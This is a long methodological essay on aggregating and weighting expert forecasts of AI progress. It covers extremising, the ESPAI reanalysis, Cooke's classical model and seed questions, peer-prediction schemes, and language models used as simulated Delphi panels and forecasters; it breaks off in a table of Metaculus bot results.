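*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that a team working closely together needs little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. A Delphi panel whose members have exchanged their reasons is much more like the close team, and AI researchers who have read the same papers and well-known forecasts probably are too.

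When panellists share an error, extremising makes it larger, even though their agreement makes the adjustment look especially safe. Suppose everyone on a panel says 80% because they have all relied on one misleading benchmark, and such events happen 60% of the time. The expected Brier score of the 80% forecast is 0.28. Extremising by 1.5 raises the forecast to 89% and the expected score to 0.32, which is worse.

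The usual formula can also move forecasts of rare events the wrong way, because it moves them away from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the move should be away from the prior, the probability people would give before seeing the evidence. Suppose the prior for some disaster is 2%, and two panellists have each found separate evidence that doubles the odds. Both say about 4%. Together their evidence quadruples the odds and justifies 7.5%, but the usual formula with a power of 1.5 lowers the forecast to 0.8%. For human extinction from AI, or the arrival of HLMI by some year, people disagree about the prior itself, so nobody can be sure which way to move the forecast.

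*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* still offers a theoretical reason to extremise a little, because under its model doing so is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to harm it. However, the model assumes that each panellist is well calibrated, and nobody has shown this for long-range forecasts about AI. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best power was below 1, presumably because the original judgements had been much too extreme.

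*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds the objection that extremising gives the organiser another number to choose, the power. A power that worked well on past geopolitical questions may not suit other subjects. An organiser could estimate it from the panel's own record if enough of the panel's questions have resolved. Otherwise, the best policy for AI timelines is not to extremise the pooled forecast.

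### Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers to see how much the published dates depended on such choices. He changed the fitted curves, replaced the mean of probabilities with the median, and combined the answers on HLMI and FAOL, which the original analysis had treated separately. The table compares his result with his reconstruction of the original method. The reconstruction gives a 50% date for FAOL of 2110, compared with the published date of 2116.

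| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The new fitted curves had a minimal effect, and switching from the mean to the median left the 50% dates for the two separate questions close to the published ones. Combining the questions therefore accounts for almost all of the 26-year shift in the headline date, from the familiar 2047 to 2073.

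The choice between mean and median mattered most at the ends of the curve. The mean gave earlier dates for low probabilities and later dates for high ones. It did not reach 80% until 2843, long after most respondents were nearly certain of FAOL, because a minority thought FAOL very unlikely even after several centuries. That minority has little effect on the median once the majority is confident.

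This also explains why the bottom row looks so precise. Its dates for a 20% and an 80% chance are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone, even though it includes answers to a second question with much later dates. The range is narrower because the median discarded the extremes, not because anyone's answer had changed, but readers could easily take it as a sign that experts are surer than the original paper suggested. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

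He is moderately confident about combining the two questions. He argues that readers will remember only one date whatever the organisers do, and that they had mostly chosen the early one. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. This is a problem, but a combined date is a doubtful solution if respondents had different events in mind when they read about tasks and occupations. Printing both dates in the same sentence would make selective quotation harder without inventing a date for an event that nobody was asked about.

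Adamczewski's most confident recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. The original graphs included a 95% confidence band that showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average. The band was narrow because there were so many respondents, and casual readers may have thought that 95% of experts fell inside it. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole graph. Adamczewski shades the middle half instead. For 2048, where his combined curve gives a 20% probability, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%.

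### Choosing a rule in advance

Researchers have proposed many more elaborate ways to pool forecasts, and most can cite a dataset on which their method did well. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, tested whether anyone can predict which methods will work. They ran 516 algorithms, submitted by 129 research teams, on the same forecasts from 1,182 people. The forecasts covered economics, politics, climate and sport over six months.

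Some algorithms beat the plain mean and median, most clearly in politics and climate. In those two fields, algorithms that did well at one time also tended to do well later. Performance was less persistent in economics and sport, so an organiser would have had less reason to expect a past winner to win again.

The researchers were overconfident about how well their own and other teams' algorithms would perform. König-Kersting and colleagues found that almost none of the features the researchers expected to predict an algorithm's accuracy did so consistently. The main exception was the use of past outcomes, for instance to calculate each forecaster's earlier errors, which was associated with greater accuracy in politics and climate.

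Long-range AI forecasting has few past outcomes to learn from, and learning from outcomes was the only thing that reliably helped in the study. The study didn't include AI questions, and some clever rule might suit them, but no one can currently identify it. An organiser can try to compensate for the lack of outcomes by giving more weight to panellists who do well on test questions, which is a separate decision from how to pool equally weighted answers.

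By default, the organiser should choose a simple rule for combining the answers and announce it before any arrive. Otherwise, the organiser of the five-person panel could see the answers first and then reasonably defend any figure from 10% to 29%. The arithmetic mean of probabilities is probably the best choice for the main result, because it keeps scenarios consistent, never scores worse than the average panellist and doesn't discard minority views. The organiser should correct obvious typing errors before calculating the mean, and print the median beside it. When the two are far apart, as here, readers will know that the answers are lopsided.

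### Treating disagreement as a result

LEAP's organisers pool by the arithmetic mean, so their combined curve includes both each panellist's own uncertainty and the differences between panellists. If panellist i's curve has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and everyone has equal weight, the variance of the combined curve is

(1/n) × Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) × Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the panellists' means. The left-hand term is uncertainty within people and the right-hand term is disagreement between them. Across LEAP's first three waves, uncertainty within people made up 49% of the variation and disagreement 51%.

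The combined forecast is that AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, but that single number leaves out the uncertainty around it. The combined curve has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance comes from individual panellists' own uncertainty, with the rest coming from disagreement between them. A typical panellist's own curve therefore has a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the panellists' means have a standard deviation of about 15. The middle half of the combined curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The median panellist's own low and high values were 9% and 28%, so quoting those would make the panel look more certain than it was.

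The balance between the two parts varies by question. For the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement made up 59% of the variation in forecasts for 2030 and 52% for 2040. The median forecast for 2040 was 25%, but a quarter of the panel said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

These proportions matter because the organiser should respond differently to each kind of variation. If each panellist is unsure, the organiser can do little except wait for evidence. If panellists are individually confident but disagree, one of them may know something the others don't, so the organiser should compare their rationales. One LEAP expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another wrote "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged." A pooled probability for rapid progress doesn't show that the panel held both views.

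A median is especially misleading when a panel splits into two camps. Suppose 51 people give an event a 5% chance and 49 give it 95%. The median is 5%, but it would jump to 95% if two people changed sides. The mean is 49% and would barely move, but nobody gave a forecast near it. It is more informative to report that about half the panel thinks the event very unlikely and half thinks it nearly certain.

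The ESPAI answers on FAOL showed a similar pattern. Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities for 2080 and for 2100, and found one large group near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI answers were lopsided in places but never split so sharply. So news reports that gave a single median year for FAOL described a middle position that few respondents held.

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from ESPAI asking each question in different forms, which could have led two people with the same beliefs to give very different answers. Adamczewski suggests that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. An organiser can check for this effect by plotting the answers to each form separately. If both camps appear within each form, the difference in form didn't create them.

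### When to publish the whole distribution

A single figure is good enough when the answers are close together and the question will resolve within months. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive rarely meet either condition, and their users often care more about the early and late ends of the range than the middle. A minister deciding how soon to have emergency powers ready needs the year by which advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving, while a pension fund may need the probability that little changes before 2060.

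The organiser should publish the full pooled curve whenever the mean and median differ substantially, the answers form more than one cluster, or a plausible decision depends on an unlikely outcome. The last condition applies to LEAP's question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The experts gave the top level an 11% chance, which their average level does not show and which the Forecasting Research Institute reported separately.

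When there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the 50% year. He suggests saying that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This makes clear that the forecast is a range, though readers could still think experts agree on that range. A second sentence could add that a quarter of respondents put the chance of feasibility by 2048 at 60% or more, and another quarter put it at 1% or less.

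For a yes-or-no event, the organiser can plot every panellist's probability as a dot. A plot of five answers, such as 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%, takes up less space than an explanation of a pooling rule such as the geometric mean of odds. The organiser should also release the anonymised answers and the code, so that readers can apply another pooling rule if they prefer and, once the outcome is known, check which rule would have done best.

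## Weighting panellists by tested performance

Equal weighting gives a careless panellist as much influence as a careful one. That is hard to defend on a panel that admits people without credentials, because the organiser has little assurance that they know the subject. The main alternative is to test everyone and give more weight to those who do well.

The best-studied method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

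### How the classical model works

The organiser writes about 10 to 15 seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the panellists don't. Panellists answer each question with three values, chosen so that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The first and third values therefore bound a 90% range.

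The three values create four bins. If a panellist is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the statistic that measures departures from this pattern:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

N is the number of seeds, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share expected to fall there. An empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score, where higher is better, is the p-value of a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated panellist would do at least this badly by luck.

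| Ten seeds | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Panellist A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Panellist B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 0.0001 |
| Panellist C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

Panellist B's 90% ranges missed seven of the ten answers, which would almost never happen if each range really had a 90% chance of containing the answer. C's ranges contained all ten answers, but C scores lower than A because ranges that never miss are probably too wide.

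A panellist could still do well by giving wide, uninformative ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each seed, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains every panellist's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score for one seed is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of that interval that the panellist's bin k takes up. The organiser then averages this over the seeds. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, while answers of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

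A panellist's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and is zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose A's ranges are all as wide as in the first example and B's are all as narrow as in the second. The product is about 0.19 for A and 0.0002 for B, so even without a cut-off A would get about a thousand times B's weight. Panellists' calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, while their information scores usually differ by much less, so the information score matters mainly when comparing panellists who are similarly calibrated.

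The organiser tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted pool the best score on the seeds. The final forecast is the weighted average of the panellists' distributions.

### What the test measures

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that most experts did poorly on calibration. Only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies scored above 0.05, though most studies had one or two who did. In a study of political violence, which is closer to AI's effects on society than volcanoes are, Calleo found that all 15 experts who had answered every seed question scored below 0.001. The model then gave 98.2% of the weight to the least badly calibrated of them.

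There is some evidence that the scores reflect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution, in which teachers did significantly better than students on both scores when the questions were technical.

But the calibration score is a rough measure with so few seeds. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues show in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that on 13 seeds a single extra miss can cut the score from 0.93 to 0.53. The score also doesn't measure closeness to the truth. A panellist whose middle value is exactly right on nine seeds out of ten can fail, because the usual convention puts all nine answers in the second bin.

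Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on every question. The table suggests the weights may not. If C knew their ranges were wide enough to contain every true value, C could raise their calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately spoiling two answers.

Cooke's defence is that panellists score best over a long run of seed questions by reporting what they believe, and that scoring each question separately has a worse flaw. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same Brier score whether it lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time. That is a fair point about calibration, although someone who noticed the coin's bias would still get a better Brier score. Few panellists are likely to give answers they don't believe, so Clemen's other question, whether the weights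 improve forecasts on questions other than the seeds, matters more.

### Whether the weights help on new questions

Early validation compared weighted and equally weighted pools on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and measured success with the formula from Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that both choices may have favoured that method. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights, but the quantities experts really want to know rarely become known soon enough, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions for testing.

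Clemen held back one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast for that question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that holding back one seed is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and pooling their forecasts correctly gives 50%. If the researcher removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool's probability of tails falls to 32% just before it is scored on the missing tail. Removing a head likewise lowers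 the probability of heads to 32%, so the pool always underrates the outcome it is scored on.

Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to score the pool, averaging over every possible split (45 with ten seeds). Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. By 2020 the count had grown to 42 of 49 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). Holding back a fifth of the seeds probably creates some of the same bias against weighting, which makes these results more convincing.

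The gain comes from narrower ranges. On held-back seeds, the weighted pool's average calibration score was 0.43, slightly worse than the equal pool's 0.54, but in the 33 earlier studies the weighted pool was about twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. The narrower range is valuable if the seeds resemble the real question, but otherwise the organiser has no good reason to report so little uncertainty.

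Success in these tests still means a higher score on the model's own formula, so half of the criticism of the early validation stands. On a simpler measure that doesn't depend on that formula, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal pool's in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions. Those predictions are far from independent, because they came from re-splitting the seed questions of only 62 studies.

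Cooke and colleagues also compared the errors of three point forecasts. Averaging the experts' middle values typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted pool of their full distributions did, and 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted pool did. Performance weighting therefore cut the equally weighted pool's error by about 12%, though this may overstate the benefit because the comparison seems to use the same seed questions that set the weights. Collecting ranges and pooling the full distributions reduced the error more than performance weighting did, and it needs no seed questions.

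Perhaps the strongest evidence for testing panellists is that some really are better than others, at least across questions on one subject that they answer in one sitting. If differences in their scores were only luck, randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among them should produce panels that look much like the real one. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, while luck alone would produce two or three such cases.

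### Unstable weights

Ten or fifteen seeds may be enough to show that panellists differ but too few to show reliably who is best. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that each ranged from zero to 100%. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, equal weights did better than performance weights however Colson and Cooke split the seeds.

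Weighting helped most when the panel included a well-calibrated expert. On average, the weighted pool scored 2.1 times as high as the equally weighted pool when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high when it was below. A panel on human-level AI may have no such expert, in which case identifying its best member would help little.

Choosing the cut-off to maximise the score makes the problem worse, because it concentrates nearly all the weight on one or two people. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds, weights without a cut-off reduced forecast errors by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while the optimised cut-off brought little or no improvement. The experts were artificial, but the result suggests that an organiser with few seeds should let everyone keep some weight.

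A simple way to do that is to blend the two schemes:

weight = (1 − λ)/n + λ × performance weight

With 15 panellists and a λ of 0.25, the expert who received 98.2% of the weight in the political violence study would get about 30%. No study has established the best λ for AI forecasts. The organiser should choose a low value in advance, raise it only as more seed questions resolve, and publish the equally weighted forecast beside the performance-weighted one.

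### The IDEA protocol

Testing doesn't show why panellists disagree, and a Delphi study relies on panellists to judge one another's reasons. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines testing with the Delphi approach. Panellists research the questions and answer them privately, see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, then answer again privately. The organiser combines the second answers mathematically, so panellists don't have to agree.

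Panellists usually give their lowest, highest and best estimates, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. The organiser rescales everyone's range to the same level of confidence. If someone gives 10 to 30 with a best estimate of 20 and 60% confidence, a 90% range would be one and a half times as wide, from 5 to 35. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this format produces less overconfidence than asking for 5% and 95% values directly.

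The aggregation step can use equal weights or Cooke's. Hemming and colleagues tried both on the Great Barrier Reef study, using the second-round answers of 58 people in eight groups to 13 questions about future monitoring results. Only 23 of the 58 had a calibration score above 0.05. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two optimised versions of Cooke's weights. As in the larger studies, the gain came from narrower ranges. However, the gain was measured on the same questions used to set the weights, and with optimised weights some groups' best estimates were worse than those of their median member. Hemming and colleagues conclude that improvement is possible but not guaranteed.

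In forecasting AI, the discussion may be more useful than the weights because it lets panellists discover that they have read a definition differently. The organiser should collect the second answers before the meeting ends. The OECD used a similar process to judge which tests designed for people AI could pass, and Baret and colleagues found that experts often said in the meeting how they would change their ratings but never went back to the survey to do so. They also warn that testing may alienate experts. Keeping individual scores private should reduce that risk.

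### Finding seeds for AI

According to Hemming and colleagues, a good seed question draws on the same knowledge as the main questions, takes the same format, and is neither easy to guess nor far too hard. It should preferably ask about the future, which for AI also stops panellists from looking up the answer. At least two people who know the field should review each seed question.

| Possible seed | Time until the answer | Knowledge it tests |
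|---|---|---|
| Best score on a named benchmark | Months | AI systems |
| An AI company's revenue next year | About a year | Markets and demand |
| Share of firms using AI in an official survey | About a year | How organisations adopt technology |
| Result of an unpublished randomised trial | Months | What AI does for people's work |

Benchmark questions are the easiest to find, but they reveal little about panellists' grasp of the economy. Forecasts on them also tend to err in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks a scenario in which the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, forecasting 88% by the end of the year. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a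 mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too low by early March. An organiser who had used only 2025 benchmarks as seed questions could have given optimists less weight just before they turned out to be right.

The chi-square test assumes that seeds are independent. Suppose AI advances faster than a panellist expected one year, and their ten benchmark seeds fall 0, 2, 4 and 4 in the four bins as a result. Their calibration score is 0.006, a clear fail. But the panellist may have made only one mistake, which affected all ten seeds. If the ten seeds carry only as much information as five independent ones, the score becomes 0.10, a pass.

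Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds in the political violence study gave about as much information as 11 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more can never give more information than about 15 independent ones. An organiser should therefore spread the seeds over different subjects and several years. Correcting the scores for dependence is fairer to individuals, but it did not improve the pooled forecast in Calleo's simulations, so it matters most when the organiser uses a score to exclude somebody.

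### Whether short-range skill carries over

Even ideal seed questions would test forecasts over months, while the main questions concern decades. Experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, so weighting panellists by their results on the seed questions might not improve the long-range forecasts at all.

Researchers can measure how quickly the weighted pool's advantage fades by setting the weights on this year's seed questions, freezing them, and comparing the weighted and equal pools on AI questions that resolve after one, three and five years. If the lead shrinks steadily, there is little reason to use the weights for 2045. A lead as large after five years as after one would make the case for using them much stronger, but would not prove it. The questions should include some on wages, adoption and regulation, to test whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries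 over to forecasting effects on society.

Such a test needs a large panel. With 60 panellists, the correlation between short-range and five-year accuracy would have to be about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance. With 390, roughly the number of experts and superforecasters on LEAP's panel, 0.10 would be enough. XPT allows a comparison of people's short-range accuracy with their long-range views, but agreement on those views is not evidence that they are accurate. Until better results exist, good performance on seed questions is a reason to trust a panellist's next forecast about AI, but only a weak reason to trust their date for human-level AI.

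### Overconfidence and training

Seed questions can also show panellists their own overconfidence before they answer the main ones. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found a lot of overconfidence among readers of his website. In late 2024 he asked them for 90% ranges for the answers to 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He published the distribution of responses before any of the questions had resolved (Carlini, 2025).

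In one survey question, respondents gave a range for the percentage of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be, even though anyone could have entered 0 to 100. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. For example, some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratories would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

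When 90% ranges overlap this little across many questions, many of them must be too narrow, although on a single question many of a calibrated group's ranges can miss by chance. Any organiser can run the same check on the day the panel answers, by finding the value that the largest share of ranges contains. If that share is often far below 90%, the panel is overconfident. A high share doesn't show that the panel is calibrated, since ranges that all overlap may still all miss the true value.

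Calibration training gives people many quick questions, shows them the answers, and tells them how often their ranges contained the right answer. Somebody whose 90% ranges contain only half the answers would need to make them about 2.4 times as wide, if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. Most people can learn to make this kind of correction. In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock's team randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training in probability, which improved their Brier scores by roughly a tenth.

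Training doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Some of Carlini's respondents gave ranges for the programming question that lay entirely below 50%, although he thought existing systems had probably passed that mark already. They needed news about AI more than practice with probabilities. Panellists also can't learn from near-term questions how wide a range for 2045 should be, because nobody knows how fast errors grow over that many years. An organiser should still offer training, since it takes only an hour and a panel that has practised is less likely to treat a 90% range as a best guess with a small margin.

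### Questions with no known answer

Seed questions and training rely on answers that somebody will eventually know. Several methods try to reward or select good answers when the correct ones are unknown, by comparing what panellists say with what they expect others to say.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the surprisingly popular rule in 2017. Panellists answer a question and predict how many others will give each answer. The organiser picks the answer that is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 65% of panellists say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average the panel expects 75% to say yes. "No" is then surprisingly popular, with 35% against an expected 25%, and it is correct. The rule works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who are wrong expect most people to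 agree with them.

With forecasts of advanced AI, nobody can look up the answer, and a minority may know that its view is unusual simply because it belongs to a small movement. Suppose 20% of a panel expects human-level AI by 2030 and correctly predicts that 20% will say so, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so the minority's view is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true. If the whole panel shares a mistaken view and expects 95% agreement, that view is also surprisingly popular, because actual agreement is 100%.

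Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described in 2005, pays each panellist according to how well their report predicts another panellist's. Suppose two people separately try an unreleased AI system and report whether it is impressive. If one finds it impressive, there is a 70% chance that the other does too. If one does not, the chance that the other does is 30%. The organiser therefore treats a report of "impressive" as a 70% forecast that the other person will also report "impressive", and a report of "not impressive" as a 30% forecast, and charges a penalty equal to the forecast's Brier score. Someone who was impressed and expects the other person to be honest faces an average penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.37 for lying.

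Each person is therefore better off being honest if the other is honest. But if both always say "impressive" without trying the system, each is penalised only 0.09. Later versions reduce this temptation by rewarding only agreement beyond what chance would produce. They still can't detect an error that everybody sincerely shares, because two people fooled by the same misleading demonstration will predict each other's answers very well.

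Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, is the most relevant of these methods to long-range AI forecasts, and XPT used it. The organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and pays each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters believe the other group is skilled and trying to find the truth, their best prediction of its median is often close to their own honest estimate. They also have a reason to work hard on a question that nobody will settle for decades.

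The answer that earns the most can differ from a forecaster's own belief when the forecaster has unusual knowledge or an unusual view. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% but expects the other group to say 5% earns more by answering 5%. Both groups could also move towards a famous published figure, and if it is wrong, everyone who repeats it still gets full marks. Choosing a second group with different training and sources reduces this risk but can't remove it. As with forecasts of a panel's vote, the organiser should also collect each panellist's own probability, pay only for the prediction, and publish both. A large gap between them would show that panellists hold a view they don't expect their peers to share.

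## Using language models as panellists

Few experts will answer more than a couple of dozen seed questions, which limits how well an organiser can test them. A language model holds no degree or post, but an organiser can give it hundreds of questions in an afternoon and score its answers as the questions resolve. It is also quicker and cheaper than a human panel. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with some experts charging several hundred dollars an hour. Human panellists also drop out, and Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, cite rates of more than 90% in some studies.

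Some researchers have used language models to simulate expert panels. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. All 50 are the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, given different instructions. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *PSI-DELPHI*, use a simulated panel to set weights when there are no measured outcomes to derive them from. Lorenz and Fritz's study is more useful to an organiser because it tests whether the answers can be trusted.

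### Scalable Delphi

The organiser writes a precise question and a package of evidence, and gives both to five copies of a language model, each with a different persona. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale without seeing the others' answers. A mediator model then summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone. The personas revise their answers, and the organiser takes the mean or median of the revised estimates. With GPT-5.1, repeating one human study this way took 11 minutes and cost $11.

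Lorenz and Fritz designed the method for quantities that nobody can observe, such as the chance that an attacker with a certain AI system would succeed against a certain target. No single outcome can show whether such an estimate was right, so they look for signs that the panel is unreliable. A panel is disqualified if it is inaccurate on similar quantities that have been measured, or if its estimates don't improve when it receives relevant evidence. Agreement with human experts and sensible rationales count in a panel's favour, but disagreement with experts doesn't rule it out, because they can be wrong too.

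A test of the simulated panel's accuracy used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. The panel saw all the scores except one and estimated the missing one. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't explain the result, because when the models had to recall scores on one benchmark without seeing any others, their average errors were 13 and 19 points.

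The estimates also responded to evidence. With the names of the agents and benchmarks hidden, the correlation was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. With full information, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92, mostly because the models knew which agents they were judging. Guessing near the average of the remaining scores is enough to produce a negative correlation, because that average is lower when the hidden score is high.

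These tests are easier than forecasting advanced AI. Estimating one score from about 20 similar ones is mostly interpolation, whereas forecasting human-level AI always means extrapolating beyond known examples. On one benchmark, the largest miss came when the hidden agent had beaten every agent shown to the panel. The tests also used a single round, so they didn't test whether exchanging rationales helps. The plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

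Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In one, about whether AI would help attackers develop malware, GPT-5.1 differed from a human panel by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6. Agreement was worse on open-ended counts and distant dates. The table gives some panel medians from the other two studies.

| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
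|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attackers with highly capable AI (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker with highly capable AI (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050, strong warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |
| Average ransom with the least capable AI, original wording | $550,000 | $180,000 | $175,000 |
| Average ransom with the least capable AI, clearer wording | – | $575,000 | $575,000 |

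The question about ransom payments was ambiguous. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and four of the five personas in each simulated panel multiplied the two. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' reasoning traces, reworded the question and ran it again. This would be hard to do with busy human experts.

Before the rewording, discussion made one panel's answers worse. One Opus persona read the question as intended and answered $575,000. When the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, that persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. Human panellists give in to the same pressure, but here the majority were copies of the same model.

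### How well models forecast now

Questions about real events are a harder test if they resolve after the model's training ends. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 older questions to three models. For 27% of them, all three models were extremely confident and correct, so Spiro flagged the answers as probably leaked into the training data. The fairest comparisons use questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

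The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on forecasting questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The difference between it and the superforecasters had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The institute cautions that superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

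Some ForecastBench questions come from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, arguing that a climate database can settle a "market" question such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that models may copy the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices.

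Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but independent evidence supports its second objection. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 did worse than the market price supplied with the question and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either, so the result shows a weakness of the test and isn't evidence that people forecast better. This matters for AI timelines because an organiser has no comparably well-tested market price for the date of human-level AI to give a model.

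Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
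| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
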